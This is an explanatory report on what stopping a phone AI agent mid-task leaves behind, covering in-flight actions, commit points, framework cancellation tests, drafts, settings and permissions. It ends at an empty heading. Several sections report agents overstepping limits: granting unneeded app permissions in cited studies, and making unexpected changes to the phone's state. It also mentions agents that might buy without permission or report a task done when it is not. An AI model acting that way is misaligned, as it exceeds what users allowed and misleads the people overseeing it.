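# What Stopping a Phone Agent Mid-Task Leaves Behind

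## How phone agents act and what their stop buttons do

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a phone by operating apps, either through their screens or through connections to them. The user asks in ordinary words for something like a ride to the airport or a repeat of last week's grocery order, and the agent opens the apps and works through the steps while the user does something else. As it works, it produces effects, which are changes outside the agent, such as a sent message, a placed order, or a switched setting.

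People change their minds and agents make mistakes, so these products have a stop button. Tapping it is meant to keep the agent from going further, but it does not reverse what the agent has already done. A leftover is anything a stopped task leaves in apps, accounts or settings. Some leftovers are trivial, such as an app left open, but others cost money.

Google offers two such agents under the name of its assistant, Gemini, and they are easy to confuse. Screen automation operates Android apps on the phone. Google previewed it in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) for a few food, grocery and ride apps in the US and Korea. Google had also brought it to India, Japan and the UK by late November, when Singh (2026) described using it in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*. The other agent, Gemini Spark, works mainly in Google's own services and on websites.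 Google launched it in May 2026 and renamed it Tasks in October. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that Google merged it with the ordinary Gemini chat at the same time.

### The loop

An agent that works on the screen repeats a loop, which Google describes in *Android Computer Control*, its developer guide to the Android system for this kind of automation. The assistant takes a screenshot of the app, and an AI model uses it to determine the next action, such as tapping "Add" beside a pizza. The assistant simulates that tap (or a swipe, or typing), the app responds, and the assistant takes another screenshot to check the app's new state. The loop continues until the model determines that the task is finished or that it needs something from the user.

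According to *android intelligent os core modules* (utzcoz, 2026), a developer's analysis of the Android source code, the system waits two to three seconds after an input before it reports that the screen has settled. An agent that waits for this report after every tap needs at least a minute for an errand of thirty taps, and the user can press Stop at any point during that time.

The effect of a stop depends on when in the round it comes. If the model is still choosing the next action, that action is never sent, and the apps are probably much as the last screenshot showed them. If the agent has just tapped a button such as "Place order", it has not yet seen whether the order went through. An in-flight action is one that the agent has already issued when the user taps Stop, but whose effect is still to come or unconfirmed. Ending the loop does not cancel an in-flight action, and its effect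 may come well after the user taps Stop.

### The routes into an app

What a stop can affect depends on how the agent accesses the app. On Android, an agent can do this in several ways.

Some phone agents act through the accessibility service, a feature for people who cannot see or touch a screen in the usual way. An app with this permission can read what other apps display and press their buttons. The agent works on the same display as the user. Stopping it ends its taps but leaves the app it was using open at whatever step the agent had reached.

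Screen automation in Gemini runs the app in a separate virtual window instead, so the user can keep using the phone. The assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, which it operates one after another, and the user grants permission in a system dialog. utzcoz found that the session ends when the assistant closes it, the assistant's process dies or the system terminates it. After that, the agent cannot tap anything.

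Only the window is virtual. The apps inside it are the ones installed on the phone, with their existing data, so a pizza the agent adds to the cart is in the user's real cart, and closing the window does not remove it. Google doesn't require developers to change their apps for the agent, so an app may have no code for handling a stopped agent. Such an app treats an interrupted task the same way it treats a customer who leaves partway through an order.

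Direct app connections let an agent act without using the screen. The agent calls a function the app offers, such as "create a note" or "find these photos", with the necessary details, and the app does the work itself. To stop a call that is already running, Android sends the app a cancellation signal. The app's developer decides how it responds. Google's reference entry *AppFunction* says the code "should try to respect" the signal, "if possible". According to utzcoz, the system gives the app five seconds by default and then drops the connection. Dropping the connection cannot recall a request that the app has already passed on to its own servers.

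A remote browser runs on Google's computers, and the agent uses it to visit websites for the user. Google explains in its August 2026 help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* that such a task can continue after the user closes the device, at least until a website asks for a sign-in or something else that only the user can do. Switching off the phone therefore doesn't stop the task, because the stop command has to reach the computer running the browser.

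The user often does not choose among these routes. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini uses a connected app instead of screen automation if it can do the job that way. Two similar-sounding requests can therefore take different routes, and tapping Stop may halt one immediately but the other only if the app acts on the stop request.

### What Google documents about stopping

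As of June 2026, Google told users to stop a screen automation task by tapping "Stop task" in the notification that accompanies it, or "Stop response" and then "Stop task" in the chat. Closing the chat does not stop the task, because Gemini carries on in the background. Users can instead choose "Take control", opening a live view of the virtual window and continuing the task by hand from the screen where the agent was working. Singh found both options on the preview page in November.

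Taking over is a different operation from stopping, both in the code and on the screen. The e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android, publishes a copy of the relevant code. A comment in it describes one form of hand-over, in which the apps move from the agent's display to the user's and the agent can no longer operate them. The session stays active, so the agent could still open other apps.

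Google's instructions for stopping Gemini cover only pressing the button. The closest thing to a warning about what a stopped task leaves behind is in the same help page's steps for finishing an order, which say that "items may remain in your cart" if the user asks Gemini to prepare an order and then doesn't complete it. The same would be true after a stop, since the instructions don't mention emptying the cart.

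A full cart does little harm, and Google's safeguards are partly meant to keep a stopped task from leaving anything worse. Gemini may hand control back to the user for passwords, payment details and the last step of a transaction, and it is meant to ask before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address. In Singh's test, the final payment was always left to the user. As long as these safeguards work, a food order stopped halfway leaves no bill. But Google does not promise that they will always work, and its list of possible mistakes includes making a purchase without the user's permission. The list also includes confirming that a task is done when it is not, which could mislead a user who has just pressed Stop and wants to know how far the agent got.

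Spark, now called Tasks, has two buttons called Stop. Google's documentation describes them on a desktop computer, where Spark can work in the user's own Chrome browser. Pressing Stop in the browser's side panel ends the browsing but not the task. Gemini then "tries to figure out the next steps to continue your task", and may switch to the remote browser, use a different tool or give up. To be sure of cancelling the task, the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box.

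The same side panel also runs tasks that don't involve Spark. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, pressing Stop or closing the tab ends those tasks. The same button therefore either ends a task or lets it continue in a browser elsewhere, depending on where the user started it. Someone who learned what Stop does from the non-Spark tasks could reasonably think a Spark task had ended when it was still running.

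Under the rules of August 2026, several other actions that a user might expect to end a Spark task did not do so either. Shutting the computer could shift the work to the remote browser. Tasks in progress ran to completion even if the user cancelled the subscription. Turning Spark off only paused its tasks, and turning it on again resumed them automatically, which could surprise a user who had meant to end them. Google also cautioned that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may have no way to stop an unintended action.

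Those rules predate a large expansion. On 17 November 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Tasks was now free in six countries, with further features starting in the US. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) lists calls to businesses and purchases among the additions. *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives an example of each from Woodward's own errands. Gemini called two car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a service appointment in under five minutes. It also bought a phone charger through Google Pay.

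Google's Gemini is supposed to pause for confirmation before it clicks "Buy", and the user can set a hard spending cap in advance. Rijo (2026) points out in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that the agent sometimes leaves the last click to the user. But once the user has confirmed, the agent can make the payment itself, and the user may not stop it until after that. If the user stopped the telephone errand while two receptionists were checking their calendars, an appointment that one of them had already written down would stay there until somebody called to cancel it.

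### An errand stopped halfway

An invented example brings the different kinds of leftover together. On a Friday evening a user gives a phone agent four things to do: silence the phone until 9, order two pizzas to Maya's address, send Maya $40, and text her. The agent starts at the top of the list. Many products would ask the user to confirm the order and the transfer, or would leave the final tap to the user altogether; suppose that the user has confirmed both. Then, with the agent partway through the text, the user taps Stop. At that moment:

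- The phone is silent.
- The pizza app has placed the order, and the restaurant has not accepted it yet.
- The $40 transfer is pending.
- The text to Maya stands half typed in the messaging app.

The phone has already been silenced, which is easy to reverse. The text is still an unsent draft. For the pizzas and the money, the result depends on whether the stop came before the commit point, the moment after which the agent can no longer withdraw an action on its own. The restaurant and the payment service determine when that moment comes.

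The route also affects what a stop leaves behind. An agent that sent texts through a direct connection would hand over the whole message in a single call, so stopping it would leave no half-typed words in the box. But the message might already be on its way, which is worse than leaving an unfinished draft.

The agent can't tell from the tap why the user stopped it. A user who has just noticed that the address is wrong wants the pizzas cancelled quickly, while someone who only needs the phone for a call may be happy for all four things to go ahead later. The agent's maker can choose from three responses, or combine them. Rolling back means acting after the stop to restore the earlier state or counteract what the agent did, for instance by turning the sound back on or cancelling the pizzas. Freezing means halting the agent and leaving everything as it is, including half-typed text, so that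 the user or the agent can continue later. Reporting means telling the user, at the stop, what the agent did, what it did not do and what is uncertain.

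## What still happens after the stop button is tapped

A stop signal has to pass through several pieces of software, and it usually reaches only the first few. Suppose the user in the Friday errand taps Stop a little earlier than before, while the agent is still ordering the pizzas. Whether the pizzas come depends on how far the order has got when the signal reaches it.

### From the tap to the server

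The tap sends a signal to the software that runs the agent's loop and changes nothing in the pizza app itself. If that software is on the phone, the signal arrives almost at once. If it is on a company's computers, as with a remote browser, the signal has to cross a network, and the agent keeps working until it arrives. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports this delay for a system where many agents worked at several sites, some of them controlling smart-home devices. In pilot runs, the sites confirmed 99% of the commands to halt or restrain an agent within about a third of a second. At the busiest site in the main runs, confirming the same share took up to 2.3 seconds.

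Once the stop signal arrives, the agent's software can drop everything it has not started, including the remaining steps and any failed step it was waiting to retry. It should also remove any question it is showing the user. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the decisions that go into the program around an AI model, lists what can go wrong if a question stays on the screen. If "Place this order?" is still there after the stop and the user taps "Allow" to dismiss it, the agent may place the order.

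When the user taps stop, the agent is often waiting for the model to choose the next action. The request to the model has changed nothing in any app, so the software can cancel it completely by closing the connection or ignoring the reply. The only danger is that the reply arrives late and the software acts on it despite the stop.

The agent cannot take back a tap on "Place order" once the phone has passed it to the pizza app, because the app has received the same input as if the user had pressed the button. If the agent instead calls a function through a direct connection to the app, the call may run long enough for a cancellation to be sent before it finishes. The result then depends on how the app's developer has handled cancellation.

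The app now sends the order to the company's server without the agent's involvement. Ending the agent's session closes the agent's window, but the order may already have left the phone. If the app gets no answer, it may send the same request again on its own. A messaging app may queue a message while the phone has no signal and send it when the phone reconnects, minutes after the user stopped the agent.

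The pizza company's server receives an ordinary order from a customer's account. It may reject the order if the card has expired or the restaurant is closed, but not because the user tapped stop, since nobody has told the company about that.

### The commit point

The position of the commit point in this chain determines what a stop can still prevent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of how agent software handles stops, places the commit point at the moment an action takes effect outside the agent. For an email, that is the handover for delivery, and for a payment, it is the request that captures the money. For the pizzas, it is when the company's server accepts the order.

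An action can sometimes be reversed after its commit point. Switching the phone to silent passes that point immediately, but the agent can turn the sound back on a second later. The pizza company may let customers cancel for a few minutes. But stopping the agent doesn't undo a committed action. Reversing it requires a new action, which somebody has to take and which may fail.

Stopping the agent may achieve nothing even shortly before the server commits an action. Suppose an email service holds every message for ten seconds before sending it and shows an "Undo" button in the meantime. The agent could withdraw the message by pressing "Undo", but a stopped agent doesn't press anything. The same problem arises in the short interval after the agent presses "Pay" and before the server commits the payment. The app might still be able to abandon the payment, but ending the agent's loop does not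 make it do so.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this interval matters. Suppose each step of a task lasts 6 seconds. In the payment step, the agent takes 3 seconds to look at the screen and choose "Pay", then presses it. The server commits the payment 0.5 seconds later. The agent spends the remaining 2.5 seconds waiting for the screen to settle and checking the result. The user taps Stop at a random moment in this step, and the signal arrives instantly.

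- There is a 50% chance that the stop comes before the press. The payment never starts.
- There is a chance of 0.5 / 6, or about 8%, that it lands in the gap between the press and the commitment. The user has tapped Stop before the payment happened, and it happens anyway.
- There is a 42% chance that it comes after the commitment, when the payment has gone through but the agent has not yet seen the confirmation.

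The agent's software can't distinguish a stop in the gap from a stop just after it. In both cases, the agent has pressed "Pay" but hasn't seen whether the payment succeeded or failed. In this example, half of all stops during the payment step leave the outcome unknown in this way. A user who assumes the payment failed and makes it again may pay twice.

A slow signal makes a stop more likely to fail. At the busiest site in Zhan and colleagues' system, the signal sometimes took 2.3 seconds to arrive. With that delay, the user has to tap Stop at least 2.3 seconds before the press to prevent the payment. The period in which a stop comes before the commitment and still fails grows from 0.5 to 2.8 seconds, and the chance of tapping during it rises from 8% to about 47%.

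Stops are likely to cluster around the steps where they matter most, because a wrong amount above a "Pay" button is the sort of thing that makes someone reach for Stop. The chance that a stop lands in the gap is therefore probably higher than the gap's share of the task. In a task of thirty such steps with a single payment, that share is half a second out of three minutes, or about 0.3%. Stops are also not especially rare, at least on a desktop computer. Joshi's log of one person's use of an agent contains 40 pieces of work that the person stopped and 320 that ran to completion.

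### Effects that landed after a cancellation

All of this assumes that the agent's software stops properly when it receives the signal. Khan tested that assumption on agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, and Joshi tested it on a desktop program. Neither tested it on phones, so their results show how agent software can fail to stop but not how often phone agents do.

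Khan tested six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used no AI model because they examined how the framework handles a stop, regardless of what a model chooses. For each framework, Khan wrote a minimal workflow with a tool that added one line to a log at its commit point, then cancelled the run while the tool was working. A framework failed if the line appeared in the log after the program that started the run had received notice of the cancellation. A second test replaced the cancellation with a deadline, which is a stop issued by software rather than a user.

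The result depended on how the tool ran. Some tools block, meaning whatever is running them has to wait until they finish. Python frameworks commonly run such a tool on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program, so the rest of the program can continue. Other tools are asynchronous, which means they return control at certain points while they wait for something.

| Framework | Cancelled during a blocking tool on a worker thread | Cancelled during an asynchronous tool | Deadline passed |
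|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Effect landed | No late effect | Effect landed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect landed | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect landed | No late effect | Effect landed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect landed | No late effect | No late effect with asynchronous tools; refuses a deadline on blocking ones |
| CrewAI | Effect landed | No result | Effect landed, and only then did the timeout appear |
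| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Effect landed | Effect landed |

In all five Python frameworks, a blocking tool on a worker thread still took effect after the cancellation. Cancelling ended the wait for the thread, but the thread kept running. Three of the Python frameworks also had results for asynchronous tools, and all three stopped those tools cleanly, because Python can end an asynchronous tool at the points where it hands back control. LangGraph.js failed to stop even asynchronous tools. The framework acknowledged JavaScript's standard abort signal, but that signal cannot interrupt work already under way.

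A person pressing Stop cannot see whether a tool will stop or carry on, which may depend on how the developer wrote it and in which language, even when the job is the same. A developer does not have to do anything unusual to write a tool that carries on. OpenAI's framework, for example, runs ordinary blocking tools in a worker thread by default.

The frameworks differed more in how they handled deadlines. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in run deadline, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, and the effect still occurred after the deadline expired. CrewAI kept the calling program waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout after the work was done. OpenAI's framework does not allow deadlines on blocking tools, which avoids setting one it could not enforce. Because the frameworks differ so much, late effects cannot be unavoidable in agent software.

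Khan also tried Temporal, an engine developers use to run long workflows that have to survive crashes. Its documentation acknowledges that cancellation depends on the job's cooperation. A running job receives a cancellation only when it sends a "heartbeat", a regular message that it is still running. A blocking job without heartbeats still took effect after the cancellation, while the same job with heartbeats received the cancellation and left no effect. Developers can therefore fix the problem, but they have to do it separately in each tool that matters.

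These results show whether an action can still take effect after a stop in each framework, not how often this happens. Khan got the same answer for each framework in at least three separate computing environments, but the stop was deliberately timed to arrive while a tool was halfway through its work. There is little evidence of how often real users stop an agent at that point. A search of the frameworks' public bug reports found two clear cases, one in which part of a LangGraph agent did not stop when told to and one in which a LlamaIndex task ran to the end after being cancelled. Other users were asking how to stop a running agent at all. Bug reports are a poor guide to frequency, though, because users who never discover the late effect won't report it.

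Khan ranks late effects after a cancellation as less serious than some other failures because each involves only one action in progress. That is less reassuring when the action is the $40 transfer to Maya than when it is a calendar entry. One action can also have many effects. Each of Khan's tools wrote a single line to a log, but a phone agent might text everyone on a guest list with one function call.

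Joshi's test is smaller but closer to what a user would experience. It used Crewroom, a desktop agent that Joshi built. Four seconds after the agent started a 30-second command, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the keyboard equivalent of a stop button. The program immediately gave the result as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect, and the program exited after about 30 seconds. This happened in all three runs.

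After the stop, the agent sent the model no further requests, and when Joshi pressed Ctrl-C while the model was still writing a reply, the program ended at once. The stop failed only for the command that had already started. Timeouts can fail in the same way. In one run, the program reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running and completed its side effect.

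Killing the whole program was a cruder method, but it worked better. When Joshi did this 4 seconds into the same kind of command, the command stopped too, in all three runs. This would not carry over to an agent that works through a phone's apps. The pizza app is a separate program, so killing the agent leaves it running with the order already on its way.

Joshi reports these results only for Crewroom, run in a mode without its usual window, so seeing them in all three runs is weak evidence about other agents. But Khan found the same mechanism in five frameworks. The software stopped waiting for the action to finish and reported this as though the action itself had stopped.

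### Whether a cancellation has to be obeyed

Much of this matters more because the program at the other end does not have to obey a cancellation. Under the 28 July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and services, a server that receives a cancellation "SHOULD" stop processing the request, free the resources it was using and send no response. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, which would be marked "MUST", so developers may depart from it if they have a reason.

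The Model Context Protocol also says a server may ignore a cancellation if it does not recognise the request, if it has already finished the work, or if the request "cannot be cancelled". The server's developer largely decides which requests fall into the last group, and could include every payment. Google's wording is no stricter for direct app connections on Android, where an app "should try to respect" the signal.

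Even when a server follows the recommendation, the agent doesn't learn from it how far the work had got, because the server sends no response to a cancelled request. The agent would get no response whether a payment function stopped before charging the card or just afterwards.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, the documentation for its Ruby software kit, the kit gives a tool inside such a server a token. A long-running tool has to check the token from time to time and finish early if it finds a cancellation. A tool whose developer left out the check runs to the end, because the kit never ends a tool by force. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a similar arrangement in their own agent software, which passes cancellations only to the tools that support them.

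The program that sent the request may also receive a misleading answer. In the Ruby kit, the request and its cancellation can travel over separate connections, so the cancellation may arrive first. The server can then ignore the cancellation because it hasn't received the request yet, and nothing prevents it from carrying out the request when it arrives. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, the calling program gets a "cancelled" error whichever arrives first. The error shows only that the caller has given up on the request, so the server may still carry it out.

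This leniency is defensible because a tool killed halfway through may have charged a card without recording the order, which is worse than either finishing or never starting. Joshi likewise notes that killing a running tool loses partial work. Only the tool's developer knows where it can safely stop, so it makes sense to let the developer decide. The drawback is that a stop button can't guarantee that a task will stop promptly, or at all, if one of the tools involved doesn't cooperate.

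### Remedies and their limits

The simplest improvement is to check for a stop more often. Suppose the model's reply contains three actions: type the address, tap "Continue", and tap "Place order". An agent that checks once per reply will carry out all three, even if the user taps Stop during the first. An agent that checks before each action will finish typing and then stop. Joshi recommends checking before every tool and every new request to the model, and Crewroom passed its tests of this. But a check can't stop an action that has already begun, which is why the 30-second command kept running even though the program checked before starting new ones.

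Late replies from the model need a different remedy. The user might interrupt the agent, correct Maya's address and let it continue. A reply that the model began before the correction could then arrive with an instruction to tap "Place order". A check for a stop won't catch it, because the agent is running again. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) solve this in TaskVM, a prototype that lets users supervise an agent through the state of their apps. Every task has a number, called its epoch. The number goes up when the user pauses the agent and changes the task, and the software discards any action the model proposed under the old number.

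Yang and colleagues say this only keeps old proposals from going out and does not reverse anything the agent has already sent to an app. In their automated tests, the prototype paused and stopped as instructed in all 36 tasks. However, the apps were offline simulations, so the tests did not cover cases where an outside company's server accepts an order just after the user taps stop.

Both remedies rely on the agent's own software to work correctly, and that software failed in Khan's tests. Khan therefore built SoundGate, a gate outside the agent's software. A few lines of code around each tool send every action to the gate, with an identifier for the run, before the tool performs it. The tool goes ahead only if the gate returns "release". Once the user cancels a run, the gate refuses every action the run submits from then on, even if a leftover thread keeps computing. The gate also recognises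 actions it has already released, which helps when a task resumes and repeats a step.

Khan repeated the cancellation tests with the gate in place and found no late effects in any of the six frameworks. In twenty customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, the gate added about a thousandth of a second to each action and blocked no legitimate ones. Zhan and colleagues use a similar device in their smart-home system. Their gateway checks each command again just before carrying it out, under the same lock that an incoming stop has to acquire. A stop and a command therefore cannot overlap, and the lamp turns on only if the command comes first.

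A gate can block only the actions that pass through it. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool still acts without being checked. Khan addresses this by having the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly instead of acting unseen. The gate can also break. If the tools cannot reach it, they have to refuse every action, and the agent can do nothing until the gate is reachable again.

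More fundamentally, the gate cannot stop an action after releasing it. Khan acknowledges that it cannot call back a released payment that is waiting for the payment service to answer. In the worked example, a gate would prevent any press of "Pay" after the stop, but it would not help with the 8% of stops that land in the half second after the press.

On a phone, that gap would be harder to close. Android's screen automation already has something like a gate for taps, since the system accepts no more of them once the agent's session has ended. But the pizza app sends the order over its own connection to the company. To hold the order back after the tap, a gate would have to control the app's traffic as well as the agent's, or the app would have to offer a way to withdraw an order it has just sent.

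## Half-typed messages and changed settings

A user can usually undo a half-typed text or a switched setting without anyone's cooperation, because it sits on the user's own phone or in the user's own account, whereas getting out of an accepted pizza order requires the pizza company's cooperation. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by how far they can be reversed, sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the person must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

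Drafts and settings nearly always meet the second condition but can fail the other two. If the agent typed over the user's own words, it may have kept no record of them, and if the phone was silent for two hours, the user may have missed a call.

### Where unfinished text sits

Text that the agent has typed but not sent can be in several places at once. The app holds the contents of the input field in the phone's working memory. Many messaging apps also save the text on the phone as a draft, so it is still there when the user returns to the conversation. Some services, including Gmail and Telegram, also copy drafts to their servers, so an email that an agent abandoned on the phone can appear half-written on the user's laptop.

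The recipient can't read the draft in any of these places, but may know that somebody is writing one, because apps such as WhatsApp show a typing indicator while the other person enters text. The indicator normally disappears soon after the typing stops, so Maya might see it appear and vanish, and then wait for a message that never comes.

Deleting the draft does not change what Maya saw. *Can You Undo It?* classifies a change that causes an incidental notification by whether the change itself is recoverable, so a deleted draft would probably still count as undone. That seems right for a text about pizza, but it would be less reassuring if the agent had started writing to someone the user had decided never to contact again.

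### Whole texts and single keys

How much of a message remains in the field after a stop depends on how the agent enters text. In Android's screen automation, the agent passes the whole text to the system in one call, and utzcoz found two versions of how the system then enters it. The newer version inserts the text in a single step, so a stop leaves either all of the message or none of it. The older version converts the text into key events and sends them 10 milliseconds apart, so the field may hold only the beginning if the agent's session closes partway through.

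Agents that work through the accessibility service have the same choice. Android Developers' *InputMethod.AccessibilityInputConnection*, Google's reference page for their text functions, lists one function that inserts a whole text and another that sends a single key. The page discourages sending keys in normal use and warns that a different field may be active by the time a key arrives. These agents share the screen with the user, so if the user taps another text box while the agent is typing, the rest of the message could end up there.

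Even with the older method, a stop is more likely to leave a complete message than a fragment. A 60-character text needs 60 key presses and 60 releases, which take about 1.2 seconds. If the agent then waits the usual 2 seconds for the screen to settle, and the model takes another 3 seconds to choose "Send", the message is incomplete for 1.2 seconds and complete but unsent for 5. A stop at a random moment in those 6.2 seconds leaves a fragment about 19% of the time.

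An agent can also send a message without leaving a draft first. Devmurari's *Add API to insert text into computer control display EditText*, the code change that added this function to Android, includes an option to submit the text right after inserting it. utzcoz found that the system does this by pressing Enter. In a messaging app where Enter sends the message, the agent types and sends in one call, so the user has no chance to stop it in between.

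Text inserted after a stop is less of a worry than a payment that goes through after one. In Devmurari's *Add API to insert text on CC display using InputConnection*, a companion change, the app discards text that arrives when the field is no longer active, so nothing is inserted if the stop has already closed the field.

### What a leftover draft can do

A complete message that the user has not approved can be sent with one tap. Because it looks finished and the "Send" button is in its usual place, a user who stopped the agent for picking the wrong Maya could open the conversation an hour later and send the text by reflex.

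The agent may also have erased a draft the user wrote. Suppose the user had left a message to Maya unfinished that afternoon, at "Sorry about last night, I". Android's text function has another option, which controls whether new text overwrites what is already in the field. If the agent overwrites, the apology is lost. Otherwise the new text goes in at the cursor, and Maya could receive the unfinished apology and the pizza announcement as one message.

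Other ways of entering text carry the same risk. The accessibility service has a command that sets the text of a field, and calling it with no text empties the field, according to Microsoft's *AccessibilityNodeInfo.ActionSetText Field*, which reproduces the Android documentation. In *MobileUse* (2025), a research phone agent, clearing a field and typing into it are separate actions. Stopping the agent between the two would leave an empty field where the user's draft had been. The user would then have to rewrite the draft from memory, unless the agent or the app had kept a copy.

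Leftover text can also spoil a later task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a web agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university on a map site. The agent had already filled in a starting point when the user interrupted to give a different one. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong trip. It edited the field in the successful run and had the site recalculate before answering.

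That case involved a correction on a website, but stopping a phone agent could cause the same problem. An address left in a delivery form could send the next order to the wrong place, whether the agent or the user places it.

### What closing the window or the app does to the text

Stopping the agent sometimes removes the draft. When a virtual display goes away, Android can either move its apps to the main screen or destroy their open screens, according to comments in e Foundation's copy of the code. Komsiyski's *Make DESTROY_CONTENT_ON_REMOVAL default VDM flag* made destruction the default for the family of virtual devices that screen automation uses. The result is much the same if the agent's program crashes, because the system then releases the display and forcibly removes any windows left on it, according to Android Developers' *VirtualDisplay*.

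A user can close the window without using the agent's own stop button. Android can show a warning when an agent launches another app, with the choices "Wait" and "Stop". According to utzcoz, "Stop" closes the whole virtual device, including any screen on which the agent was typing.

When the screen is destroyed, any text that existed only there is lost. A draft that the messaging app had already saved survives, as items in a cart do. According to the code comments, the destruction follows "the usual lifecycle", so an app that saves drafts whenever a screen closes should still be able to save them here.

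The same distinction applies if the user closes the app by hand. Android Developers' *Save UI states*, a guide for people who write apps, sets out what survives:

| Where the text is | Android ends the app while it is in the background | The user swipes the app away, force-stops it or restarts the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory only | Lost | Lost |
| Saved state, a small record that lets Android rebuild the screen | Survives | Lost |
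| A draft on the phone's storage or a server | Survives | Survives |

Android automatically includes a standard text box in an app's saved state if the developer has given the box an ID, according to Android Developers' *Saving state with fragments*. The user cannot see whether the developer has done so.

Force-stopping the messaging app is a poor way to get rid of an unwanted message. The text looks deleted, but any saved draft comes back when the user next opens the conversation. Force-stopping is an equally poor way to keep a message. Taking over is safer than stopping in that case, since the app stays open with the text still in the field.

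### Settings with no draft stage

The user can normally catch a message before it is sent, but most settings change fully as soon as the agent taps a switch. Stopping the agent can still leave a task with several switches partly done. If the user asked it to turn off notifications from five shopping apps, three might be off and two still on. Settings pages with a "Save" button, such as an address form, behave more like messages, because the edits don't take effect until somebody saves them.

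An agent makes some changes because the user asked for them and others only to get the job done. Suppose the pizza app won't show its menu until the phone's location is on. The agent turns location on, intending to turn it off again after the order. The user never asked for location to be on and may not know that it is.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) offers a way to record the difference. It concerns agents in general rather than phone agents. Each operation *i* in a task gets a goal value *g*ᵢ. A value of 1 means that the effect should be present once at the end, and a value of 0 means that a temporary, reversible effect should be gone. If *x*ᵢ is the number of times the effect is actually present, the task has reached its goal when

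*x*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ for every operation *i*.

In the Friday errand, silencing the phone has a goal value of 1 and turning on location has a goal value of 0. If the user taps Stop during the pizza order, both changes are in place, so *x* is 1 for each. The phone is silenced, as the user wanted, but location is wrongly left on because the stop cancelled the step that would have turned it back off.

Without such a record, anyone inspecting the phone after the stop would see that location is on, but not whether the agent or the user turned it on. Turning it off could also be a mistake, so the agent needs to note the earlier value before changing it.

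How much a leftover change matters depends on the setting. If location is left on, every app that already has permission to use it can keep doing so, and the battery may drain a little faster. An agent might also turn off a VPN, a service that hides the user's internet traffic, because a shop's website refused the connection. If the agent is stopped before turning the VPN back on, the user might browse for days thinking it is still running.

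Android's screen automation can keep agents away from many of these switches. utzcoz found a strict mode in which an agent can open only the apps named for its session, so it could not open the Settings app unless that app was named. Agents that use the accessibility service don't have this restriction, so they are more useful for changing settings but also more likely to leave a setting changed.

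### Permissions and account settings

An agent can easily grant permissions in passing. For example, when an app opens for the first time and shows a dialog for microphone access, the agent may tap "Allow" just to dismiss it. Unless it was a one-time grant, the app keeps that access after the agent has stopped.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how often agents do this. The researchers gave four AI models 67 tasks in five Android apps and inserted an artificial permission dialog at the third step of each. Some dialogs asked for access that the task needed. Others asked for something it did not need, such as a clock app requesting the microphone so that the user could turn off alarms by voice, when the task was only to set one. The rates at which the models granted unneeded permissions varied widely:

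| Model | Unneeded permissions granted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% |

Telling the models to consider whether the task required the permission cut Gemini's rate of unneeded grants to 22.7%, and it still granted 94% of the permissions that the tasks did need. A stricter, step-by-step instruction cut unneeded grants to zero, but Gemini then granted only 31.8% of the needed permissions. Newer models may do better, and real dialogs appear at less regular times than in this test, which showed one at the third step of every task.

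Screen design can also affect which permissions an agent grants. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three screen-operating agents on tasks that each required one permission, using screens designed to nudge them towards granting more. The agents completed 98–100% of the tasks but chose the minimum permission in only 12–40% of cases. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have had no reason to look for the extra access.

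A user may press stop too late to prevent an agent from granting an app permissions, because the dialog tends to appear when the app first needs the access, which is often early in the task. This problem should not arise in the same form in Android's screen automation. utzcoz found that the system always blocks the component that shows permission dialogs from opening in the agent's window, which leaves these decisions to the user. The risk is greater with agents that share the user's display.

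Settings in an online account outlast anything in the agent's window. Suppose the agent sends the pizzas to Maya by saving her address as the default in the pizza app, planning to change it back after the order. If the user taps Stop before it does, Maya's address remains the default on the company's server. Deleting the app won't remove it, and it will also appear on the user's tablet. The user can correct it in a minute, but may not notice the change until next Friday's dinner goes to Maya. Google intends Gemini to ask before changing a delivery address, which would help here if the question makes clear that the change is permanent.

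Agents also make changes that the task does not require. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) ran nine agents on a simulated phone and compared the phone's entire state before and after each task. Depending on the agent, 4.7% to 14.5% of runs produced unexpected changes. These runs were not stopped early, and the count includes every kind of unexpected change, including unintended messages. Still, the results suggest that a user who restores only the settings the task involved will sometimes miss another setting the agent changed.

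### The silenced phone and the half-typed text

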